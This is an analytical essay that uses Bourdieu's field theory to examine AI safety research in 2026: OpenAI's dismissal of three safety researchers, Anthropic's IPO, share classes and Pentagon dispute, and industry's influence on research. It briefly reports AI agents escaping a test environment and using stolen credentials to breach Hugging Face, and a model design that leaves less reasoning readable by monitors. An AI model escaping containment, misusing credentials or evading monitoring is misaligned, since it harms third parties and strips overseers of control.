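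Former employees have also complained about OpenAI's control over publications. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance at the company, told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on research into the risks of AGI (AI with roughly human abilities in all areas). He said communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what was fit to publish. The economist Tom Cunningham left in September 2025 and described a tension between rigorous analysis and informal promotion in his farewell message, according to TechBriefly's (2026) summary of a Financial Times report. These accounts come from people unhappy enough to leave, but they match what other former staff told Transformer about how papers were reviewed.

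### From the Hugging Face breach to the dismissals

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped a testing environment. The agents had used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI asked METR, the non-profit evaluator, to investigate. As Nolan explains in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (2026), METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, had six days inside the company, which critics thought was too short. Korbak was METR's technical contact, and Balesni also worked on the investigation. METR published a detailed report in late August.

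On 1 September the news site The Information reported on the design of OpenAI's new model, Astra. Leading models write out their reasoning before they answer, and safety researchers read this "chain of thought" for signs that a model intends to misbehave. The new design reportedly improved Astra's performance but left less of its reasoning for people to read.

OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026). The security team suspected Korbak, Wang and Balesni of passing details of model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood. In September it called the three into meetings, asked them to unlock their personal phones and then asked to see their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging service. The team found that some chats used disappearing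 messages.

Free Press Journal dates the dismissals to 1 October. OpenAI said that day the employees had handled sensitive information outside its procedures and broken the trust its work required. Bloomberg reported that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure.

On 8 October the three published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They denied being the source for The Information and said the article had undermined their work on limiting designs that are hard to monitor. They gave their accounts of the dismissals in the letter and in posts that Forlini quotes in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026).

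| Researcher | Work at OpenAI | Reason for dismissal, by the researcher's account | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | Monitoring models' reasoning; contact for METR | How he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow the policies of the time |
| Wang | Safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use | Opening an executive's email | She had access for recruiting, had asked for its removal, and reported an accidental click within minutes |
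| Balesni | Alignment tests; work with other companies on keeping models monitorable | Talking too much to outside safety organisations | He kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing material |

The letter asked OpenAI to keep its commitments to embed outside auditors in the company, preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and let its researchers talk openly with other safety organisations. The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a reason to end or restrict its work with METR. On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised independent evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's.

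OpenAI replied the next day that a thorough investigation had found breaches of clear policies, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). In a statement quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), it said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The company told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct with several violations, and did not connect this to METR or the Hugging Face investigation. It also denied abandoning its safety commitments, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

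On 29 October, twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives, led by Greg Casar of Texas, sent Altman a letter with 11 sets of questions and requested answers by 13 November. They asked what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why this justified dismissal. As a further complaint, they cited a New York Times report that two other employees had warned executives, months before the breach, that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). Executives reportedly replied that quick testing was necessary to meet the planned release dates. The representatives also asked OpenAI to keep its pause on its most capable models until independent oversight was in place.

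### What remains in dispute

The researchers say they never gave OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company. OpenAI says they broke its rules on sensitive information. These accounts could differ partly because the two sides disagree about what was confidential. Balesni says he removed sensitive details from documents, but an employer might still consider what remained confidential.

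They also disagree about the rules. OpenAI calls its policies clear, but according to the letter, staff were writing the policies for the Hugging Face investigation while it was under way. Both could be right if OpenAI had a settled rule about model designs but none about what to tell an investigator. Dated copies of the policies would help resolve this. OpenAI has not published its detailed evidence, though employers often have legal reasons to keep personnel matters private.

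METR's role is harder to establish. Korbak says OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that his communication with METR was the reason for his dismissal. The Wall Street Journal's account is about messages to Greenblatt, who worked for a different organisation, Redwood. Permission to discuss an investigation with METR would not automatically cover private messages to Redwood, but private messages do not prove that anyone revealed a secret. The disappearing messages make both claims harder to check, since they could have contained evidence of a leak or evidence clearing the researchers. Wang's account concerns an executive's inbox and does not mention METR, so the three dismissals may have different explanations.

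### Who judged the researchers

OpenAI investigated the researchers, decided they had broken its rules and dismissed them. Safety researchers elsewhere could object but had no formal part in the decision. The letter appealed to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, Safety Advisory Group and Mission Advisory Council, all of which are part of the company's own oversight system.

Peers had already recognised the three researchers' work. Before joining OpenAI, the three had started a position paper on monitoring models' reasoning with authors from several companies, and two of the three were lead authors. Wang coined the term "pacing", which became widely known through a petition that 394 OpenAI employees signed. OpenAI faulted the three for how they had handled information, which even talented researchers can mishandle, and did not criticise this work.

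Even so, rules about communication affect research. In Bourdieu's example, a journal run by physicists set the penalty for physicists who took their discoveries to the newspapers. OpenAI, by contrast, is a company deciding which of its employees' conversations with outside scientists are legitimate. That gives it some control over whether competitors can check its employees' work, and Bourdieu considered such checks necessary for reliable science.

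### What their standing was worth elsewhere

On the day news of the dismissals broke, Casar said that OpenAI appeared to be firing whistleblowers, and Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* (2026) reported that campaigners supported the researchers. National news organisations covered the letter a week later. In Bourdieu's terms, the researchers had converted their scientific standing into political and press support, though their standing may not have been the main cause, because the summer's hacking incidents had already made OpenAI's safety practices a national story.

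Despite this support, OpenAI had not reversed its decision by the end of October. Individual members of Congress can ask a company for answers but cannot compel it to respond. California's attorney general had stronger powers and had served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, but that inquiry concerned cybersecurity incidents and risks, not the dismissals.

Earlier departures suggest that many safety researchers keep their standing when they leave. Sutskever founded his own company, while Leike and OpenAI co-founder John Schulman joined Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had started. Andrea Vallone, who led work on ChatGPT's responses to people in mental distress, also went to Anthropic. Of the three dismissed researchers, Korbak had previously worked at Anthropic, Wang at Britain's AI Security Institute and Balesni at Apollo Research.

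Most of those people chose to leave. Dismissal for an alleged leak could be more damaging, because employers may worry about their own secrets. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* reports that OpenAI had dismissed two other researchers in April 2024. One, Leopold Aschenbrenner, said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. He later wrote a widely read series of essays on AI and started an investment fund. The other, Pavel Izmailov, later worked at Anthropic and then became a professor at New York University. Neither career ended, but two cases can't show how employers usually react.

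Judging from famous names is also a problem. Kokotajlo estimated that the number of OpenAI staff working on AGI safety fell from about 30 to 16 in 2024, and journalists followed only a few of those who left. A better study would trace all of them, including those who took less influential jobs or left AI altogether. It would also have to separate reputation from skill. Anthropic might hire a former OpenAI researcher because peers admire them or because very few people know how to train a large model. If employers were paying for reputation, a well-known researcher should get better offers than an obscure one with the same experience.

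### Who controlled the means of research

Korbak had been trying to find out why people could read less of the reasoning of Astra-class models. To continue that work, he would need access to the models and to details of their training, both of which OpenAI controls. He could study models that anyone can download, but the cause might be different there. His reputation could get him another job, but he might still be unable to continue this research.

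In January 2026, several people left Thinking Machines, a start-up led by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, and some returned to OpenAI. A former OpenAI researcher told Fortune (2026) that money was the main reason. Fortune reports that access to computing may also have mattered, since new AI companies lack the very large clusters of chips that older ones own.

METR also depended on OpenAI, which let it in to investigate the Hugging Face breach and decided how long it could stay. An evaluator with an excellent reputation can refuse to endorse a company that gives it too little access, but the refusal hurts the company only if customers, investors or governments care.

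### Whether dismissals show a lack of autonomy

Dismissals happen in autonomous fields too. A university may dismiss a professor for faking data, and a hospital may dismiss a doctor for revealing patients' records. AI companies also have secrets they can reasonably protect. A rival could copy a model's design, and if that design makes models more capable but harder to monitor, safety researchers might not want it to spread either. OpenAI had another security case that autumn, when an engineer was under arrest, accused of bugging an executive meeting room. The engineer has pleaded not guilty.

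Safety researchers may also break confidentiality rules more often simply because their work involves more outsiders. Suppose that any conversation with an outsider has a one in 1,000 chance of revealing something it should not. A researcher who has five such conversations a year has about a 0.5% chance of at least one breach. For a colleague who has 100, the chance is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095

or nearly 10%. A company that punished every breach equally would then dismiss safety researchers far more often than others, without any hostility to safety. It might still discourage useful conversations.

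The best test would compare how OpenAI responded to similar breaches by different people. If it dismissed safety researchers for disclosures that led only to a warning for engineers, that would be strong evidence of unequal treatment. OpenAI could make this comparison from its own records, but news reports can't replace those records, because journalists are more likely to hear about a dismissed safety researcher than about a dismissed accountant.

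Capability researchers do not have complete freedom at OpenAI either. Jerry Tworek, who led the development of its reasoning model o1, left in January 2026 to do research that he said was hard to do there. The limits on safety researchers may therefore have more to do with working for a company than with the prestige of safety research. Bourdieu had noticed similar limits on employees of large research organisations.

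Protections for researchers are better evidence of autonomy than the number of dismissals. A university can end a tenured professor's appointment only for adequate cause or in exceptional circumstances such as a financial crisis. Under a 1940 statement by the American Association of University Professors, which many universities have adopted, an accused professor should receive the charges in writing before a hearing, and a committee of fellow academics should, if possible, consider the case. Korbak says he never received a written reason. OpenAI could still have dismissed him after such a hearing, but he would have known the charge and could have answered it before people who understood the work.

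Most American academics don't have tenure, including nearly all doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers. Tenure protects a salary and some freedom to choose subjects, but it doesn't give anyone the right to use a company's model.

Many American research universities refuse contracts that let a sponsor veto a paper, though they often allow a short delay so that the sponsor can apply for a patent or remove its confidential information. A similar rule could let an AI company protect its model designs without suppressing unwelcome conclusions. It would have addressed Kokotajlo's complaint but probably not settled the October dispute, which was about private communication.

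Whistleblower law would not have helped much either. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, explained in a post quoted by Nolan that California protects employees who report wrongdoing to the government, to law enforcement or inside the company. He knew of no law that protected disclosures to outside safety groups and thought there probably shouldn't be one, though he withheld judgment on whether OpenAI had acted rightly. One argument against protecting such disclosures is that a private group has no public duty to keep a secret. But regulators may lack the expertise to recognise a technical danger, and a company's managers may be responsible for it.

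In June 2024 current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter asking for an anonymous way to report risks to a company's board, to regulators and to an independent organisation with relevant expertise. If companies and researchers agreed on such an organisation in advance, it could receive confidential information under fixed rules, and employees would not have to guess whether a conversation was allowed. Korbak, Wang and Balesni similarly asked OpenAI to state clearly how its staff may work with outside safety groups.

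## Anthropic's need for money and where the model fails

Korbak, Wang and Balesni could keep their reputations if they changed employers, but they would lose access to OpenAI's models. Anthropic's founders had avoided this problem in 2021 by leaving OpenAI to start a company that would train its own models. They could then decide what to study and publish, as long as someone paid for the chips, electricity and salaries. In November 2026, Anthropic raised about $79 billion in its initial public offering.

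In Bourdieu's model of culture, poets gained standing by turning down money. A frontier lab has much less freedom to do so, which is the most serious difficulty in applying the model to AI.

### What a reputation for safety bought

Anthropic's first investors are good evidence that it turned a reputation for safety into money. In May 2021 it announced a $124 million round led by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had funded research on AI risk for years. Sam Bankman-Fried, an effective altruist who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and also funded AI safety projects, led a second round of $580 million in April 2022. Anthropic had no product to sell yet. But its founders, including Tom Brown, the first author of the GPT-3 paper, also knew how to build large models, and an investor who cared only about profit might have paid for that skill.

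Later investors had clearer commercial motives. According to *Anthropic's S-1*, Augment's page for investors, Amazon has committed up to $33 billion. Google also has a large stake. Both companies sell cloud computing to Anthropic, so some of their investment returns to them as sales. Augment cites a Fortune report that roughly half of both companies' recent profit gains from AI came from the rising value of their Anthropic shares. Anthropic's reputation for safety may have made it a more comfortable partner, but these deals make sense without it.

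Recruitment is a stronger case. Jan Leike moved to Anthropic soon after criticising OpenAI's treatment of safety, and Anthropic's interpretability work also attracted researchers. Job offers could show how much Anthropic's reputation is worth, but the companies do not publish them. If a researcher turns down $1.2 million a year from a rival to earn $1 million at Anthropic, the other differences between the jobs, including reputation, are together worth at least $200,000 a year to that person.

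Customers seem to care more about how well the models work than about safety. *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever* attributes Anthropic's distinct position to its focus on business customers, and says that many people consider its programming tool, Claude Code, the best of its kind. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, up 45% from the previous quarter. Mowshowitz found this disappointing, partly because users disliked several recent Claude models and OpenAI's Astra had impressed them. Anthropic still ranked highest in the AI Safety Index, so a worse reputation for safety is an unlikely cause of the slowdown. Safety may matter more to some buyers, such as a bank worried about what a model will do with its records.

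### The public offering

Anthropic submitted a confidential draft of its share registration to American regulators on 1 June (Anthropic, 2026). Its latest private funding round, of $65 billion, had valued it at just under $1 trillion (The Decoder, *Claude maker Anthropic files for IPO with the SEC*). On 10 November it proposed selling 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. Eight days later it set the price at $83 and increased the number of shares to 980 million. The sale therefore came to $81.3 billion, of which $79.4 billion was for the company, before fees, and the rest for existing shareholders. The price valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion (Scripps News, *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share*, 2026).

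Investors paid more than Anthropic had expected, even though it had warned them about "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Risks of all kinds take up about 94 of the filing's roughly 300 pages, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). The warnings evidently didn't put investors off, but there is little sign that a commitment to safety attracted them. In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic wanted to claim a grand mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal company, and it played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. If Anthropic had expected investors to pay extra for that willingness, it would have advertised it.

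SpaceX is a rough comparison. It owns xAI, which had a D in the AI Safety Index at the time of SpaceX's offering in June and has since received an F. The offering raised $75 billion at first and $85.7 billion in the end, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026). SpaceX also launches rockets and sells satellite internet, so its investors were not judging xAI alone. Still, xAI's poor safety grade did not stop SpaceX from raising about as much as Anthropic.

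### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh shareholders' financial interests against a public purpose and the interests of the people the company affects. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce this duty, so someone harmed by a Claude model could not sue the directors under it. The company also separates ownership from control. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, sets out five classes of shares.

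| Class | Main holders | Votes | Financial rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | At most 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| F | A company that seven co-founders own (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of the board | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
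| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires them | Yes |

The Trust has five seats, and its trustees may have no financial interest in the company. Disinterestedness was an unwritten expectation among Bourdieu's writers, and Anthropic has made it a formal requirement for trustees. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, names the four current trustees. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who chairs the Trust, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, and Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank. Ben Bernanke is a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard physicist. None of them made their name in AI safety research. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a body for good governance, not for AI safety. That may not make it any worse at supervising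 a large company, but its authority comes from medicine, finance, physics and government, and safety researchers have no formal part in choosing the board.

The founders' single F share gives them 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else, including the election of the remaining directors. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic shares. At $83 a share, a founder with about 240 million shares owns $19.9 billion of stock and would keep about $4 billion. Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into a public benefit fund, which implies a total of roughly 17 billion shares. The seven founders therefore own about 10% of the company. After their gifts they would own 2% and still hold 50.1% of the general vote.

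The founders' control can lapse. If most of them can't agree how to vote, the F share's votes are split in the same proportion as the A shares' votes, so the other shareholders decide. The F share disappears if fewer than three of the seven founders remain in the founders' company for 90 days.

Membership in the group of seven founders who will control Anthropic matters more than the title of founder. Ben Mann is not one of the seven, though Anthropic says it is still fair to call him a co-founder, as Dina (2026) reports in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*. He has kept the title's symbolic capital but has no part in the vote.

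Outside shareholders have almost no power to make Anthropic put profit first, but the Trust's power over the founders is less secure. Mowshowitz reads the structure as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust. Investors' acceptance of this structure doesn't prove that they trust the founders' views on safety, because 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares, and many of their founders had no public mission to protect.

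Lichtenberg compares Anthropic's share structure with that of The New York Times, where special votes let one family elect most of the board. Other shareholders therefore could not force a change of editorial policy. But in 2009 the paper still had to borrow $250 million from the Mexican businessman Carlos Slim, at about 14% interest. Special votes stop investors from dismissing the people in charge, but they don't oblige anyone to lend, invest or buy the product.

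### What the Pentagon dispute cost

In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US government use its models for every lawful purpose, because those purposes could include mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, then sanctioned Anthropic under two laws on risks in the government's supply chain.

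Anthropic challenged both decisions. In August a federal court in California largely sided with the company, ruling that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against it for its speech. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, November 2026) explains that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

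Bourdieu's model describes part of this well. A poet gains recognition from other poets by refusing a powerful patron, and the refusal counts for more if the poet gives up a lot. Anthropic gave up more by refusing than by publishing a safety framework, so the refusal is better evidence that the company meant what it said. But the company also had practical reasons to worry about unreliable models in weapons, so we can explain its decision without assuming that it wanted recognition.

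The size of the cost is unclear. Anthropic told investors that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the cases end, and that customers might delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts. Lawyers include such warnings even for things that may never happen. Revenue was still growing quickly in the third quarter, months after the sanctions, though it might have grown faster without them. Comparing sales to defence contractors with sales to similar firms that do no government work would give a better estimate.

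Anthropic was able to refuse partly because it had so many other customers. The paper *How Fields Vary* describes a similar pattern in the history of journalism, where newspapers that could sell information and advertising no longer needed political patrons. They came to depend on those sales instead, but this gave journalists more room to set their own terms. A market can therefore give a producer some independence from the state, which Bourdieu's contrast between art and commerce tends to obscure.

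### Why a poet can refuse the market for longer

In his 1983 essay on literature, Bourdieu ranked the types of writing in nineteenth-century France by the money they made. According to Siencnik's notes on the essay, drama was at the top, with big profits from a limited middle-class audience. Novels could make big profits for a larger number of writers. Poetry made almost nothing, and by the 1860s poets wrote mainly for each other. The ranking by prestige among writers was roughly the reverse of this order.

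That order depends on costs as well as taste. Staging a play requires actors and a hall, while writing poetry takes little more than time. Still, some costly productions did not cater to commercial taste. André Antoine's Théâtre-Libre, founded in Paris in 1887, used subscriptions to fund plays that ordinary theatres would not risk, but Antoine left it heavily in debt in 1894.

Bourdieu did not express the difference in numbers, but a simple formula helps. A producer can do without paying customers and new investors for

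savings / (yearly costs − yearly money that comes without conditions)

A poet who spends $20,000 a year and has a private income of $15,000 can live on savings of $50,000 for ten years. If the private income is $20,000 or more, the poet never has to sell anything. This was Manet's position as a painter.

The same calculation for Anthropic gives a surprising result. Mowshowitz reports that it had raised $141 billion by the time of its filing and still had $131 billion. The public offering added $79.4 billion, for a total of about $210 billion. In the third quarter its adjusted operating margin was 11%, so its costs were about 89% of revenue, or $60 billion a year. With no unconditional income, it could last

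210 / 60 = 3.5 years

without selling anything. The adjusted figure probably omits some costs, while a company that stopped serving customers would also save on computing. Even so, Anthropic could apparently stop selling for a year or two without running out of money, which makes it less plausible that the market left it no choice but to weaken its pledge to pause.

Anthropic could not stay at the frontier if it stopped selling. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that the filing lists $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure, and Mowshowitz puts all of Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. Spread evenly over ten years, $800 billion would be $80 billion a year, more than Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter rate. Rivals would also keep training better models. Unlike a poem, which is no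 worse when another poet spends more, an AI model loses its place at the frontier when a competitor trains a better one.

The cultural model therefore fails in a fairly specific way. Bourdieu's avant-garde could wait years for recognition because waiting cost little and their position depended on other artists' opinions. A frontier lab's position depends on spending that has to grow, and most of its funders expect a return. It can refuse a particular customer, as Anthropic did, or delay a product, but it can't routinely do either.

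### Film and physics

High costs alone do not abolish peer judgement. Film-makers still have their own criteria, even though a film can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. (Bourdieu only touched on film, as *Fields of Cultural Production* notes.) In 2010 the American film academy, whose members work in the industry, gave the award for best picture to *The Hurt Locker*, which had earned a tiny fraction of what its competitor *Avatar* had. Film-makers can also make cheaper films, such as *The Hurt Locker*, which cost about $15 million. In France, a public body supports films using taxes on cinema tickets and other sources, and a committee that includes film professionals chooses some of the scripts.

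Finding a new particle at the highest energies is expensive. The Large Hadron Collider near Geneva cost about five billion Swiss francs, and governments paid for most of it. Two teams, ATLAS and CMS, built separate detectors on the same machine. In 2012 each found evidence of the Higgs boson with its own data, so each could have contradicted the other. This meets Bourdieu's condition that competitors have the means to check a result, even though hardly anyone could afford to build a second collider.

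Physicists still depend on whoever pays. The US Congress cancelled an even larger collider in Texas in 1993, after spending about $2 billion, although many physicists wanted it. But unlike those who fund AI companies, governments don't fund colliders to get a product to sell, so physicists can share a collider with rival teams without commercial loss. If Anthropic gave competitors the same access to an unreleased model, it would be giving away the product it needs to sell.

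AI researchers also once had money with few conditions. Baird (2021), in *Problematising speed in and around organisations*, describes British AI in the 1960s as restricted production. The state-backed Science Research Council paid for most of it and gave little direction, much as the American defence agency did. In 1973 the council published a review by James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician from outside AI. The review was largely critical but praised work that met industrial needs, and large cuts followed. Substantial money returned in 1983 through the £350 million Alvey Programme. Its funders included the trade and defence ministries, and researchers had to turn their work into commercially or militarily useful products.

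AI researchers had helped to win this money by warning of competition from Japan. Baird interviewed 33 people, but few of them had worked in AI in the 1980s, so this part of the history relies mainly on documents and other historians. Still, the history suggests that a public funder can end researchers' autonomy if they have no other funder, so private ownership is not the only threat.

### Whether the richest organisations define good research

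Bourdieu remarked in 1991 that heads of large research organisations favour methods only such organisations can afford. He added that powerful researchers consecrate a subject simply by investing in it, because others then expect work on it to be rewarded. In his last book on science, he warned that industrial corporations and military research could take control of science. If he was right, companies' wealth should affect what other AI researchers study and admire, as well as who builds the largest models.

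Companies build most of the models. *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 2023) found that industry's share of the largest ones rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. About 70% of new American PhDs in AI went to industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. Stanford HAI's 2025 AI Index, which used the broader category of notable models, found that nearly 90% of those from 2024 came from industry. But academia was still the main source of highly cited papers in the same report, so companies had not taken over all of the prestige.

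*Towards Industrial Convergence* (Houssard, 2025) examined whether academics were adopting companies' habits. The study took 9,253 papers in four areas of AI from a website that links papers to their code, and sorted them by where the authors worked. Academics alone wrote 79.5% of the papers, companies alone 5.1%, and mixed teams 15.5%.

To measure how widely each group's subjects ranged, Houssard used Shannon entropy:

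H = −Σ p ln p

Here p is the share of papers on each topic, and a higher H means a more even spread. If a group divides its papers equally among four topics, H is ln 4, or 1.39. If 70% of its papers are on one topic and 10% on each of the others, H falls to 0.94. A larger set of papers will usually contain more topics, so Houssard repeatedly drew samples of equal size. Academic papers were more varied in all four areas. Mixed teams combined topics similar to those of purely industrial teams.

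Mixed teams were also the most successful overall, with the most citations over two years and code that was much more popular on GitHub than purely academic code. Purely academic papers received more citations than purely industrial ones, but industrial teams did better on GitHub. Houssard concludes that academics gain resources and attention from working with companies but give up some of their norms, while the companies gain legitimacy.

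Bourdieu's remark partly predicts this, since papers that follow industry's interests do well with other researchers. But if companies could define good research, their own papers should have received more citations than academic ones, and in this sample they did not. The mixed teams' success may also come from selection, since companies can choose their academic collaborators and are likely to pick people whose papers already do well, on subjects that interest the company. A fairer test would follow the same academics before and after their first paper with a company. If money has the effect Bourdieu described, their topics and citations should change afterwards.

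Publication rates support the idea that academic and company researchers still want different things. In Houssard's sample, 23.2% of academic papers had later been formally published, compared with 14.3% of mixed papers and 4.7% of industrial ones. Databases often record AI conferences poorly, so the true figures may be higher. The gap still makes sense if academics need publications for their careers and company researchers mostly don't.

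### Bourdieu's own theory of firms

Bourdieu analysed companies differently from poets. *The Social Structures of the Economy*, published in French in 2000, examines the French market for family houses. Large builders competed with small local ones, and they differed in money, technology, organisation, sales networks and reputation. The largest firms influenced the conditions in which the others competed. Companies also competed for influence over the state, whose rules on loans and subsidies helped determine who could buy a house and what kind they wanted.

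This theory fits Anthropic better, partly because it treats reputation as only one of a company's resources. We can then expect a company to sacrifice its reputation, or let it decline, when something else matters more. That would explain why four companies weakened their pledges to pause even though doing so hurt their reputations somewhat. The theory also makes the state a central part of the competition. The government was Anthropic's customer, then its opponent in court, and in September its partner in the White House accord, all within eight months.

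Bourdieu also treated each firm as a small field where executives with different skills and shares of ownership compete to set its policy. The division of power among Anthropic's founders, trustees and employees is easier to understand in those terms than as a struggle among artists. The same is true of OpenAI's disputes over who may approve a paper.

Bourdieu's theory is less useful for explaining the content of research. It can explain why a company wants mathematicians' approval, but not why mathematicians admire one theorem more than another. Economists could also explain much of the companies' behaviour through market power and lobbying. The theory adds most where a company's standing affects what others will accept from it, as when Anthropic's early framework became a model for governments.

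### Strategic action fields

The sociologists Neil Fligstein and Doug McAdam offered a more general theory in *A Theory of Fields* (2012). They define a strategic action field as a group of people or organisations that deal with one another and broadly agree on what is at stake, who has power and what the rules are. Incumbents, the established members, benefit most from the rules, while challengers wait for a chance to change them. Many fields also have governance units, such as trade associations or standards bodies, that keep the field running and usually protect the incumbents.

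Fligstein and McAdam give cooperation a larger role than Bourdieu. People with enough social skill can persuade others to join a coalition by giving them a shared purpose, which they may believe in themselves. This helps explain how six rival companies came to sign the same accord. Under Bourdieu's cultural model, we would expect each company to emphasise how it differed from the others.

Their theory also deals better with sudden shocks. Each field depends on others around it, so a crisis in one can upset the rest. The collapse of FTX took money away from safety researchers and eventually put a large stake in Anthropic up for sale. Neither event was related to the quality of anyone's research. The Pentagon dispute was another outside shock, and it put a leading company at a disadvantage its rivals had not created.

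The accord's minimum standards, due in January, will be an early test of Bourdieu's theory. If the six companies act as incumbents usually do in the theory, the standards will closely match what they already do and will be harder for smaller companies to meet. Standards that required expensive changes from the six would count against the theory, or suggest that the government had more power over them than it seemed to.

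The theory's weakness is its breadth. Fligstein and McAdam also count single organisations and social movements as fields, whereas *How Fields Vary* limits the term to people in the same professional or specialised practice. A description that fits both a church council and a chip company leaves out why researchers care about a proof or an experiment.

*How Fields Vary* also points to a smaller change in Bourdieu's model that might be enough. Some fields, such as the academic study of the European Union, have contests for prestige but no group of members who live mainly by the field's own rules. American think tanks seem similar, and they lie in a space between fields, as Eyal and Thieser say AI safety does. Frontier AI may be another example. Its companies compete for recognition, and some of their researchers care deeply about what their peers think, but no frontier lab can fund itself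 through recognition alone.

One way to check would be to look for an exception, such as a publicly funded laboratory that trained models nearly as capable as the best and let rival scientists test them, as physicists share a collider. Such a laboratory would give AI the independent group it lacks. Its researchers could publish unwelcome results without threatening their employer's sales, though they would still have to persuade a government to keep paying for the chips.
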